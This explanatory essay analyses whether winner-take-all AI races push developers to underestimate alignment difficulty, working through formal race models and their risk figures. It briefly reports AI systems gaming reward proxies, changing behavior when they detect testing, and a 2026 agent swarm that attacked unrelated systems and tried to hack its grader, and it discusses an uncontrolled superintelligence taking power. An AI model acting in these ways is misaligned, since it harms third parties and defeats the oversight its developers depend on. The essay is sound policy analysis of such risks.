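# Winner-take-all AI races and the incentive to underestimate how hard alignment is

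## What is the claim, and would the winner really take everything?

Alignment, in artificial intelligence, means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. It is a problem because developers train these systems instead of writing in their aims line by line. They reward the behavior they want and end up with whatever happened to earn the reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, good behavior in training is weak evidence of a system's aims, because many different aims would produce the same behavior in training and different behavior later. Testing does not fully solve this, because the most advanced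 systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior in response.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an example from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the damage was small. Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic and admits to milder incidents there, worries about a more capable swarm with the same misalignment.

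Alignment difficulty is how much time, work and caution it takes to make a powerful AI aligned. Nobody knows how much is needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that no evidence can settle the question before sufficiently capable systems exist, and informed people disagree widely in the meantime. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Perceived difficulty is how hard a developer or government believes alignment is, rightly or wrongly.

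A racer is any company or state competing to build very powerful AI first. The race is winner-take-all if the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize. Precautions are safety work that lowers the chance of disaster but slows the racer down, such as testing for three more months or pausing training to work out why the last model misbehaved.

### The claim, link by link

The claim is that a winner-take-all race leads racers to underestimate alignment difficulty, and so to take too few precautions. It is a chain with four links:

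1. Racers expect that whoever first builds very powerful AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
2. Only an aligned AI delivers that prize. An AI with aims of its own does not work for the racer that built it.
3. "Alignment is easy" therefore becomes a convenient thing for a racer to believe, because it makes the prize look both reachable and safe to reach for.
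4. A racer that believes it takes fewer precautions.

The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. No one has to lie or be stupid, and it is easy to do when the evidence can't settle the question. Still, the process can stop at several points. Racers may not come to believe that alignment is easy, even if the belief would be convenient. A racer that does believe it may still take precautions because its customers or its government insist.

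### Four explanations for the same scene

Suppose a company cuts the safety testing of a new model from six months to six weeks, and its chief executive tells a legislature that the risks are manageable. The race may have distorted her judgment, but that is only one of at least four explanations that fit what the legislators saw.

Her belief may be distorted. In that case, she would have thought alignment was hard if nothing had been at stake, but the prospect of winning has biased how she reads the evidence. The four-link chain describes only this case, and not every way of underestimating the problem. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction because nobody has any experience of it. They also warn that apparent success at aligning early systems could make governments complacent, much as decades without a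 nuclear war have done. Those would be underestimates too, but they could happen without any prospect of winning a race. To show that the race is responsible, one would have to find that people judge alignment to be easier as the stakes of winning rise, with the evidence about alignment held constant.

Or perhaps nobody changed her mind. The woman who testified may have been an optimist from the start, while colleagues who thought alignment very hard declined to join the company, quit, or lost the argument over who should run it. That would be a selection effect, a pattern that arises because of who ends up in a position. Rendall and colleagues mention a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If several developers honestly disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them can decide for everyone.

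The testimony may also be insincere. The speaker may be privately worried but say otherwise because investors and regulators are listening. A researcher who relied on her speeches and interviews would then record optimism she doesn't feel. Rendall and colleagues find the same ambiguity in alarming statements. They think some of the Americans who insist that China is racing toward superintelligence probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

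Finally, she may believe what the evidence supports and still decide to race, using "manageable" to mean a risk she is willing to take. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang imagine officials who accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. Such officials may understand alignment correctly, and in formal models of AI races, safety can fall even when nobody misjudges alignment.

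It matters which explanation is true because each calls for a different remedy. If an executive's belief is distorted, better evidence about alignment from someone she trusts might correct it. If she already has the odds right, that evidence won't help, and she needs some reason to expect that her rivals will slow down too. If she is insincere, outsiders need to be able to see what the company knows; Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. If selection is at work, persuading her may achieve little, since the next optimist in line would take the job. All four explanations can easily apply at once within a company, among different people.

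### Is a decisive advantage on offer?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as an edge in technology and other respects that is big enough "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one changes over time, since a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. World domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from everyone else's weapons.

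Many influential people talk as though someone is about to meet this standard. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a belief in Washington that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking, gains a permanent strategic advantage. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the US government treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, but the article itself denies that either America or China can achieve true dominance. Much of this talk comes from the industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives made the case in newspaper advertisements and white papers.

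What racers say is weak evidence of what they believe, as the testifying executive illustrates, and their conduct is more equivocal than their talk. Rendall and colleagues note that the US has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government convinced that the loser loses everything would be unlikely to do that. They also don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Some racers probably do expect a decisive advantage, but not every speech about winning is evidence that the speaker expects one.

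The main argument that the winner would take everything is that AI can speed up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual reasoning before criticizing it. In this argument, AI that can do most human work can also do AI research, so each generation helps build the next one faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Great numbers of these systems then accelerate the rest of technology and the economy, and superiority there leads to military superiority. Amodei reports that the first part is already happening. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing role in building its successors.

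Even a short lead could bring a decisive advantage if AI progress speeds up. Suppose one racer is three months ahead and both follow the same path. At the ordinary pace, the leader is ahead by three months' worth of progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, a tenfold speedup. If AI itself improved ten times as fast, the same three months would contain thirty months' worth of progress at the old rate. While the pace is still rising, the gap in capability keeps widening even if the leader stays three months ahead.

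Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough. People who believe the winner would take everything seem to assume that at some level of capability, AI can overpower everything below it, including AI just one level down. There may be no such level. Perhaps a racer at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but could do little to one at level 29. In that case, the winner would need a very long lead, and arriving first would be worth much less.

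On current evidence, leads in AI are short. One measure is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained system's internal numbers so that anyone with the hardware can run it. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had equaled its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags were also short, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B on its release and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds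 a longer lag in a field with obvious military uses.

These numbers compare only released models, and Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also measure how far the leader is ahead of models that anyone can download, but its closest rival may keep its models closed and be only weeks behind.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's lasting advantage over China is its computing power, not its research lead of a few months. It agrees that the research lead could vanish overnight if China stole a model or distilled one, which means training its own model on answers from a stolen model or on answers bought in the ordinary way. But the US has about nine times as much computing power as China. By Parrack's rough estimate, a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might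 let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The country as a whole could also put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. This is a serious response to the point about the short lag, but nine times the AI labor would not by itself let the US dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

Rivals can also act against the leader, and they have more reason to stop it the closer it comes to dominating everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and no quick fix would get them to four or five, so a state that cannot match the leading model may be able to steal it. If theft fails, the state could resort to sabotage or a missile strike on the data center.

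*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what a country leading the AI race would actually be ahead in. Bauschard is responding to Amodei's warning that Chinese AI projects could "militarily dominate democracies" if they got ahead, for example with AI-driven drones. He accepts that the US should keep up with China, but thinks the argument leaves out most of its steps. The US might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A drone also requires minerals, components, a factory and a trained military unit, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide. For a lead to matter, it would have to be in a specific capability, such as launching cyberattacks that the other side could neither detect nor recover from, and it would have to outlast the next model release.

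Some historical evidence supports him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI advances are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Rendall and colleagues also report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They reply that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair point, but the same uncertainty means nobody can count on a superintelligence to give the winner control of the world.

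Finishing first could give the winner a decisive advantage, but it seems wrong to assume by default that it would. The winner would have to gain a long lead, protect it from theft and sabotage, and turn it into physical power before anyone caught up. A fast enough intelligence explosion might make all of that possible.

### Why the expectation matters even if it is wrong

The claim about underestimating alignment, though, depends more on what racers expect to win than on what they would get. An executive who thinks her company could win everything has the same motive to believe that alignment is easy whether or not she is right about the prize. Racers do not have to be confident, either. A government would take seriously even a one-in-ten chance of dominating the world, or of a rival doing so.

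A simple set of payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows how the fear of being the only one to hold back can sustain a race even if the winner would not take everything. With a decisive advantage on offer, they score racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, so each side gains by racing if the other holds back. Their doubts about that advantage lead them to lower the 4 to 3, which removes the gain. But a side that holds back while the other races still scores 0, against 1 if it races too. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, because with these numbers racing is never the worse choice, and it remains the better one for a government that expects its rival to race. They note that the numbers are only illustrative.

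Each side's behavior therefore depends largely on its guess about the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that starts racing persuades its rival that it must race too. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think that China was determined to race to superintelligence, but they thought it might feel compelled to if the idea of a race took hold. The result could be worse than a race. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Beijing would be acting on its belief about the American lead, so this could happen even if the lead turned out to be worth little.

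### A race that nobody wins

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a decisive advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the leading systems. They add that an intelligence explosion, the most likely route to a long lead, also makes losing control more likely, because development then happens faster and with less care. Rendall and colleagues make the same point in terms of international relations. A state with an obedient superintelligence might place itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place itself, and whoever built it would then have lost along with the rivals they had beaten.

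Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI could slip out of human control and then forgetting this when he treats Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. The charge is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and fears military domination "even if they avoid those risks". But Amodei also describes American companies as "carefully preventing" the same risks. Someone who fears both a rival's victory and an unaligned AI has an obvious motive to believe that his own side has alignment under control. That motive does not make the belief false or show that the race produced it, and Amodei is hardly complacent, since his essay's main proposal is to slow down.

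Even an aligned AI would not make the winner safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list dangers that remain, including a preventive war started by the losers and a gradual, voluntary handover of power to AI systems. But without alignment there is no prize at all, so the value of racing depends on how hard a racer thinks alignment is. The expected value of finishing first is the值 of the prize times the chance that the AI turns out aligned, minus the harm from a disaster times the chance that it does not. If a racer lowers its estimate of the chance of alignment from 90 to 30 percent, the expected prize falls by two thirds and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 70 percent, so the race may no longer be worth running. A racer that has already decided to run will find the higher estimate more comfortable.

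If the prize goes only to a racer whose AI is aligned, the same calculation also gives a racer that badly wants the prize a strong reason to find out how hard alignment is. The claim therefore holds only if the comfort of believing that alignment is easy influences racers more than the consequences of being wrong.

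## Why does a race reduce safety even among developers who judge the danger correctly?

A racer can judge the danger of its AI correctly and still take fewer precautions than it would like. Each precaution slows it down, and if it slows down enough to lose, its precautions achieve nothing because the outcome depends on the winner's. Economists and philosophers have modeled this mathematically, mostly with racers who know the odds. Any effect of wishful thinking would be in addition to what these models predict.

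### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

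A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of it. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1, which is about as winner-take-all as a race can be.

The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by more than three points on average, so one point rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes fewer precautions.

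Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its precautions to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its AI works in 90 percent of those cases, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut. The cutting stops when both reach 0.5, because a team that then cut to 0.4 would win 59.5 percent of the time but lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. Although neither team misjudged anything, each now expects half its original payoff, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent.

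The general formula comes from comparing a small gain with a small loss. Suppose every team takes precautions at level s and one team lowers its own level by a tiny amount ε.

- **Gain:** its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- **Loss:** the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

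At the equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

whenever μ is less than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls as skill becomes more important. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it gives up little by making its victories less safe.

### Why information can make the race more dangerous

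In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was nearly true that teams did not know their own capability, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers know much more now, and they can compare their models' test scores with their rivals', so the paper's other two cases have become more relevant.

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. A team with capability x takes precautions of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability. The strongest possible team therefore takes precautions of 0.5, the same as it would without information, and every other team takes less. A weak team rarely wins whatever precautions it takes, so it has little to lose from making a win more dangerous.

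In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader takes precautions of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's precautions are 0.6. The runner-up could draw level only by cutting its own precautions to 0.3, which would give it a payoff of 0.3 if it won. It already expects 0.3 from letting the leader win (half of 0.6), so it has no reason to cut them. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would try to overtake. A leader with a close rival therefore can't take many precautions without putting its lead at risk.

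With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all choose precautions suited to an average situation. Informed teams can take fewer precautions when caution would most hurt their chances of winning, such as when they are weak or a rival is just behind. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the danger if they are uninformed, but leaves much of it if they are informed.

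One exception in the table is that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. In the two-team race with e = 0.5, the risk is 42 percent with public information and 56 percent with private. If μ rises to 3 in that race, private information becomes safer, with a risk of 8 percent against 16. Private information leads to a dangerous outcome only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak and quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows, whereas public information leads to a dangerous outcome whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes unlikely more slowly. Having no information is safest at both values of μ.

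These results partly depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves the chance of winning by more. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In a less decisive race, it tends to reduce the danger, because states that find they are far apart compete less. Their example of a close race that became public is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower began to prioritize the speed of the American satellite program only after the launch, and the US launched its own satellite within four months.

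In a version of the model where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both sides take even fewer precautions than when only the winner can cause one, because each side's care does less to protect it. This version seems closer to AI development, where a lab in second place is still running powerful models.

### More racers, and races nobody wants to win

In the basic model, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result from a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

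More competitors do not increase the danger in every model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes some unknown point. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Extra teams can also reduce the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues if capability is private and μ is high, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be one of the weak, careless teams. It seems fairly safe to conclude that having a rival is dangerous, but much less safe to conclude that additional rivals increase the danger.

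In the 2026 model, firms also race when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

Suppose a firm values winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −100, and the AI has a 15 percent chance of being catastrophic whoever builds it. Even a firm certain to win would expect 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 from building it. But if three rivals are going ahead anyway, the firm expects −15 from staying out. Joining as one of four equals adds a quarter of 8.5, or about 2, for a total of about −13. Joining is therefore the better choice unless the firm's entry pushes the risk above about 17 percent.

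An executive in this position could warn the public that AI might kill everyone, ask for regulation, and invest billions in building it, all without lying or fooling herself. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules would relieve the pressure to keep up.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, more resources can make the race safer because firms may spend some of them on safety, so a policy that slows every firm down could increase the risk.

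### When disaster is worse than losing

At maximum enmity, teams in the basic model consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is a strange view if the disaster is human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be far worse than losing, and in its model a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest.

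They give each of two states a choice between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C. Consider two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race where the outcome is fairly predictable from capability. Working through their formulas gives two thresholds:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
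- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races.

When the outcome is harder to predict, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to bring victory. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, keeps going.

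*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It treats the catastrophe as a cost that both racers bear, so the cost cancels out when either one compares moving now with waiting. Both then race because they fear coming second. The two models differ in whether a racer can lower the chance of catastrophe by holding back. If the disaster is just as likely whoever wins, its size doesn't affect the choice. But if a careful winner would be safer than a careless one, as Roussel and colleagues assume, a state that pauses keeps some chance of a safe victory, and a large enough catastrophe cost C will outweigh the prize.

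The second assumption seems more reasonable, since precautions are meant to make the winner's AI safer. But most people would say extinction is far more than nine times as bad as beating a rival is good. Under this assumption, a government that agreed, and accepted the 15 percent figure, should pause even if its rival didn't. A government that races may care enormously about winning, or mostly about the next election. It may also put the risk well below 15 percent, which it might do if it thinks alignment is easy.

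### How near the finish line is

The models so far assume that racers calculate their best strategy. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), players instead copy the strategy of whoever is doing better, so careless behavior can spread without anyone working out an equilibrium. The three strategies are to always follow safety procedures, to always ignore them, or to start out safe and then copy the other player's last move. Ignoring the procedures speeds up development by a factor v, but a player who always ignores them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

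If the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on which of three ranges p falls in. Suppose v is 1.5, so that careless players develop 50 percent faster. Two careless players split the prize just as two careful ones do, only sooner, so both are better off careless if p is below 1 − 1/v, or 33 percent. But careful play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent. The 3 is there because a careful player gets half the prize against another careful player and nothing against a careless one, while a careless player gets the whole prize against a careful player and half against a careless one. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness still takes over.

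Adding more teams widens this range, because a single careless team can beat a group of careful ones. If the prize is very far off, the income from each round of development matters more than the finish, a team caught breaking the rules loses a lot, and careful play usually prevails. Han and colleagues also find cases where teams are too cautious for their own good. So believing that very powerful AI is close can encourage teams to be careless, whatever they believe about alignment.

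They warn against regulating every race in the same way, and recommend forcing caution in a short race only in the middle range. That advice is somewhat suspect because they measure welfare by the players' average winnings. A 30 percent chance of a setback may be worth taking for a company that would lose its investment, but not for bystanders who would die.

### How much faster do racing labs go?

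*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify a race between three leading AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share improves the lab's chance at a commercial prize but raises the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe at any lab eliminates what all three stood to gain.

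Gan's model takes most features of the race as inputs. He assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, figures he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. The model's new results are its estimates of what the same labs would do under other arrangements.

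| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The prize rewards speed, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

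The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three labs jointly. At 0.06 percent, it nearly halts capability research, although safety research continues and the labs keep acquiring chips. The labs would choose this out of self-interest, without any concern for the public.

Labs don't do this separately because a racing lab needs a much larger safety gain to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard of the takeoff by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 points again make up for the later profits, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

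The contest's share of the risk depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, which is that labs don't count all the hazard they add. If the contest is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the level under the common rule. If labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed three times its proper weight, including the benefit of a better chance of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement.

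That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Removing the contest then produces 69 percent of the improvement if it is done first and 20 percent if it is done second. Making the race less winner-take-all would still help, but the labs' failure to count the danger they impose on one another would be the larger problem.

Risk also rises with the number of labs. Two labs would take almost 28 months and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five would put everything they could into capability research and run an 81 percent risk. Here each new lab adds its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms.

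#### Publication, restraint and the Accord

A surprising result is that open publication would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to rush for the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to take the full danger into account. But this requires complete and immediate publication. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and secret research would restart the race. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. Current AI companies are only partly open, so we can infer little from this result about them.

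Restraint by one lab helps much less than binding all three. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. This achieves about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. The University of Chicago article reports a more hopeful result, that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what each lab will be worth anyway, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

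Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. Raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs respond by putting more into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4 percent. The model doesn't assess how well the audits would work.

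#### How much depends on the inputs

These percentages are not forecasts. The case for delay relies on safety researchers learning something useful each month. Without that learning, delay in this model only means more time with dangerous systems, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, that each lab picks one research share and sticks to it, and that labs care only about their own final payoffs, not about revenue from customers along the way or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

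For some plausible inputs, the model can't reproduce the race it assumes. No reward for speed makes half the computing power an equilibrium if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or if the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although for a broader question. At such low risks, impatience and uncounted hazard are enough to make labs race even faster than he assumes, without any prize for winning.

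Gan finds that removing the contest first closes most of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, though the share ranges from 69 to 96 percent when inputs are changed one at a time. In all of these versions, the labs know the hazard exactly.

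## Does it matter how hard the racers believe alignment is?

In most models of AI races, every racer knows the true odds. Roussel and colleagues, for example, treat the cost of an unaligned superintelligence as an objective fact, and only conjecture that different beliefs about it would change whether a moratorium makes sense. To see what happens when racers underestimate how hard alignment is, one has to add that mistake to the models. In most of them it makes the race more dangerous. In some it makes almost no difference, and in a few cases the pessimists are the ones who keep racing.

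### A mistaken belief in the basic model

In the basic model by Armstrong and colleagues, a winner with precautions s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The following illustration builds on that model but is not one of their results.

Let θ stand for perceived difficulty. Every team believes that the probability of disaster is θ(1 − s), when it is actually 1 − s. If θ is 1, the teams are right. If θ is 0.8, they think the risk is four fifths of what it really is, whatever precautions they take. All the teams share the same θ here, and a race between teams with different values of θ is a separate problem.

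The equilibrium again comes from comparing the gain and the loss when one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε. The team now believes a win would succeed with probability 1 − θ(1 − s), so the gain it expects is εe(1 − θ(1 − s))/μ, and the loss it expects is εθ/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ/(en) − (1 − θ)/θ

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The term μ/(en) is the original answer, and (1 − θ)/θ is what optimism takes away. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the results are:

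| Perceived difficulty θ | Precautions | Risk the teams believe they run | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (too pessimistic) | 0.7 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Underestimating the difficulty by a fifth halves the precautions, because the mistake has two effects. Starting from precautions of 0.5, a team with θ = 0.8 thinks a win would succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 50, which makes winning more tempting. It also thinks each cut in precautions reduces safety by a fifth less than it really does.

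In the table, teams that underestimate how hard alignment is (θ = 0.8) expect a 60 percent risk of disaster, while teams that judge it correctly expect only 50 percent. The first group expects more risk because they know that every team is taking fewer precautions, believing the problem is easier. So an executive who gives a high probability of disaster may still be underestimating how hard alignment is. To find out, one would have to ask how dangerous AI would be at a stated level of precautions.

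The damage optimism does depends on the race. Five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 take precautions of only 0.2 when they judge the difficulty correctly, and underestimating it by one sixth is enough to make them take none. But if capability matters more (μ = 3), two teams take full precautions and continue to do so until θ falls below two thirds, because they have so little to gain from cutting corners that a moderate underestimate doesn't change their choice.

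A shared underestimate changes nothing if everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is at its maximum. The leader then takes precautions equal to its lead, however easy it thinks alignment is, because a runner-up that dropped every precaution would still only draw level. With lower enmity, optimism reduces the leader's precautions, because the runner-up becomes more willing to take risks to get past. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's precautions fall from 0.6 to 0.35 when θ falls from 1 to 0.8, though they never fall below 0.3 at any θ.

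### When both racers would rather slow down

In the basic model, each team chooses its precautions once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed whenever they like and respond to each other. This allows pacing, which means holding back AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

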